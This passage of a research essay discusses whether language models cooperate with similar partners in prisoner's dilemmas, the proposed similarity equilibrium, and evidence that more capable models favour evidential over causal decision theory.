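Models are probably alike partly because laboratories train on much of the same public text and fine-tune for similar qualities, such as helpfulness and a polite tone. Another likely cause is *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. They sometimes do this unintentionally, because text written by AI is now common on the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination by AI-written text as causes, but they didn't test either. Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases follow the base model more than the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the similarity comes more from pretraining, at least for those biases.

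The cause of the similarity matters because similar outputs can come from different priors. Suppose one laboratory teaches its model coin B's result during fine-tuning, and a second laboratory pretrains a model on text that the first model wrote. Both models now answer that coin B landed tails, and they might answer every other question alike. But if each is updateless from its base model's beliefs, the first pays Omega for coin B and the second refuses.

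Two models' current answers don't reveal their priors, even if the models learned everything at the same stages, because conditioning on a result discards the odds they gave it beforehand. Models with the same prior may also give different answers because they have read different reports. Similar outputs are therefore evidence of similar training, but they don't establish that the models share a prior or a starting point.

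### Telling models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat their resemblance to a partner as a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told each of nine models that its partner's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, and explained that this meant how alike the two reason when they face the same strategic problem. It also said that each player was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the partner saw the same information. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model gave ten responses at each step.

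When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. This fits the finding of Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once. The similarity percentage stated in the prompt changed most models' choices.

| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Sharp switch from defecting to cooperating |
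| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Gradual move from defecting to cooperating |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Move from defecting to cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows defected at 0% and cooperated fully at 100%, and they generally reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

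Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning in the responses. The models almost always aimed to maximise their own points and seldom mentioned the pair's total. As the percentage rose, they argued more often that similar players would reach the same decision. So the cooperation seems to come mostly from self-interested reasoning of the kind EDT recommends.

Models can also use high similarity to argue for defecting. In one response at 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that an identical reasoner would notice this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned similarly. Both models accepted that the two choices would match, but they worked out the best choice first and only then predicted that the partner would make it too.

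The prompt's wording affected whether some models cooperated. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt included only a statement that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour with a new kind of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a *similarity equilibrium*, a player who considers a change expects each of the others to make the same change with some probability b, and otherwise to stay put. If everyone now plays s, the condition for two players is

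$$u(s,s)\ \ge\ u\big(s',\,b\,s'+(1-b)\,s\big)\quad\text{for every alternative }s'$$

where the first entry is the player's own strategy and the second is the other's. At b = 0 this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the players must choose the best strategy that both could follow.

Take the basic prisoner's dilemma from the Kimi K2.6 experiment, in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. (Kundu and colleagues added 1 to every payoff, which changes nothing here.) If both players cooperate, each gets 1. A player who switches to defecting gets 0 if the other switches too and 2 if not, so switching is worth

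$$b\times 0+(1-b)\times 2=2(1-b)$$

This is no better than 1 as long as b is at least 1/2. If both players defect, each gets 0, and switching to cooperation is worth

$$b\times 1+(1-b)\times(-1)=2b-1$$

which is an improvement when b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium above 1/2 and mutual defection the only one below it. Randomising doesn't change this, because cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. The threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. For the losing side of a bet between models with different priors, the same ratio gives the threshold of 25 percentage points found earlier.

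The formula predicts how models should respond to other payoffs. If a player still gives up 1 to cooperate but the other player receives 5 or 10, the threshold falls to 20% or 10%. When Kundu and colleagues made these changes, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at similarities between 10% and 30%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched abruptly at 50% in the original game. These results are good evidence that some models calculate with the percentage instead of just responding to friendly wording.

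Models may still switch at different points because "80% similar" is ambiguous. The equilibrium assumes that a partner who doesn't join the change keeps its current choice, but some models assumed that a partner who didn't match them would do the opposite. Under that assumption, at similarity x, cooperating is worth x − (1 − x) and defecting is worth 2(1 − x), so cooperating is better only above x = 3/4. The expected payoffs in one of Claude's responses at 80% similarity fit this calculation.

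The fit was worse in some of the other four games. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half before they share it equally. The threshold is again 1/2, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated. In the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers can undercut each other, Gemma cooperated only at 100% similarity. In the stag hunt, where hunting together pays best but hunting alone pays nothing, models already tended to cooperate, and low similarity made them more cautious. In Chicken, telling models how similar they were usually made them swerve more often.

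Kundu and colleagues present the equilibrium as a description of behaviour and leave open whether an ideal agent would follow it. A causal reasoner would reject it, because changing its own strategy doesn't cause the other player to change theirs. In an earlier proposal, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players submit policies that respond to a signal of how much the two policies differ. This gives even a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate, because submitting a less cooperative policy changes the signal and may lose the other player's cooperation.

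### When a similarity score is evidence

In the equilibrium, b is the probability that the other player would change along with this one. Measurements of similarity between models mostly record how often their answers match, which is a different quantity. Suppose two models each cooperate 90% of the time, choosing independently. Their choices match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but when one defects, the other still has a 90% chance of cooperating. If both models know these rates, b is zero, and an EDT agent should defect despite the high match rate.

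The models were poor at judging how informative a score was. Kundu and colleagues told them that each score came from one of ten sources, including a difficult academic exam, moral dilemmas, a personality test, and random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the noise, but when a random score was 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

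The researchers then calculated real scores for five of the models from their responses to four sets of questions. The models' answers were very similar on every set except the academic exam, where they often differed. When the models rated each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on the exam. High scores produced cooperation. With scores from the moral dilemmas, the models earned on average about 73% of what they could gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

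GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five, defects at every score. A partner that cooperates with it because of a high score loses 1, while GPT 5.4 mini gains 2. For a model about to play a prisoner's dilemma, knowing whether its partner cooperates with similar players is more informative than knowing whether the two agree on moral dilemmas.

### Shared reasoning and past play

A model might cooperate with a copy because it recognises itself, or because it expects the copy to reason as it does. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel used more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to separate these explanations. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This suggests that identity mattered only as a sign of shared reasoning. If so, models from different laboratories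 could cooperate for the same reason copies do.

Such models rarely have a trustworthy similarity score, but they may be able to judge similarity from behaviour. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that models which planned ahead consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models saw either their full history with each other or a record of how each had played against the same third parties. The second arrangement is a better test of whether models judge similarity from behaviour, because two models that have never met cannot be repaying each other.

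Meulemans and colleagues explain the result by saying that an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence about similar agents, and infers which agents are similar from their past behavior.

This kind of cooperation doesn't need a common prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how it resembles the others. One model may give an election result a probability of 80% and another 20%, and they may still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs don't depend on the election. Each only has to believe that b is above 1/2. If one of them is wrong about that, it may cooperate while the other defects.

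Cooperation in these games also doesn't need a common starting point. A model chooses before it knows what its partner has done, so an updateful EDT agent can cooperate using all its present beliefs. The starting point matters once a model has learned something that makes its part of the policy a pure loss, such as the result of a bet or of Omega's coin toss. An updateful model then has no reason to pay, however similar the other party is, unless paying is evidence about something it can still gain. None of these experiments put models in that position.

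### Abler models and causal decision theory

DTBench, the benchmark that the Kimi K2.6 researchers used to measure attitudes, tests a wider range of problems. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, most written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 have no agreed answers and ask about attitudes, such as whether one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

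More capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend in 2025, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. Across models from all developers, the correlation between capability on DTBench and attitudes against CDT is about 0.8. It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and about 0.55 for OpenAI's.

Being better at working out what EDT recommends can't fully explain why more capable models' attitudes fit it better. If all models leaned equally towards EDT and differed only in this skill, a model's general capability would not predict its attitude to a scenario once we knew how well it answers the capability questions about that scenario. But general capability still predicts attitudes after accounting for those answers.

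Training text may also contribute. Newer models may have been trained on more text from LessWrong or influenced by it, and distillation could have passed Claude's attitudes on to other developers' models. The very high correlation among Anthropic's models fits an explanation specific to that company, but excluding them only lowers the overall correlation from 0.80 to 0.78. Multi-agent reinforcement learning may also be a cause, although the Kimi experiment showed that it can push a model towards CDT instead. The simplest explanation is that better reasoning leads models to favour EDT. But capability has risen along with release dates, so anything else developers changed over the same period could produce the same correlation.

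Some of the answers may also reflect deference. In one test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but took only one when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers. If a model gives the answers it expects experts or its developer to approve of, those answers may not reliably predict how it would act when something is at stake.

The trend is almost no evidence of whether models are updateless, because EDT and the updateless theories give the same answer to most DTBench questions. A model that takes one box before learning what the predictor did might follow either. When researchers ask directly, models typically say they prefer functional or updateless decision theory to updateful EDT. But that answer doesn't specify a prior, and the model could be updateless from its base model's beliefs, its deployed weights or the start of the conversation. To find out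 which, researchers would have to vary the stage at which the model learned each result, as with coins A, B and C, and see which coins it pays for.
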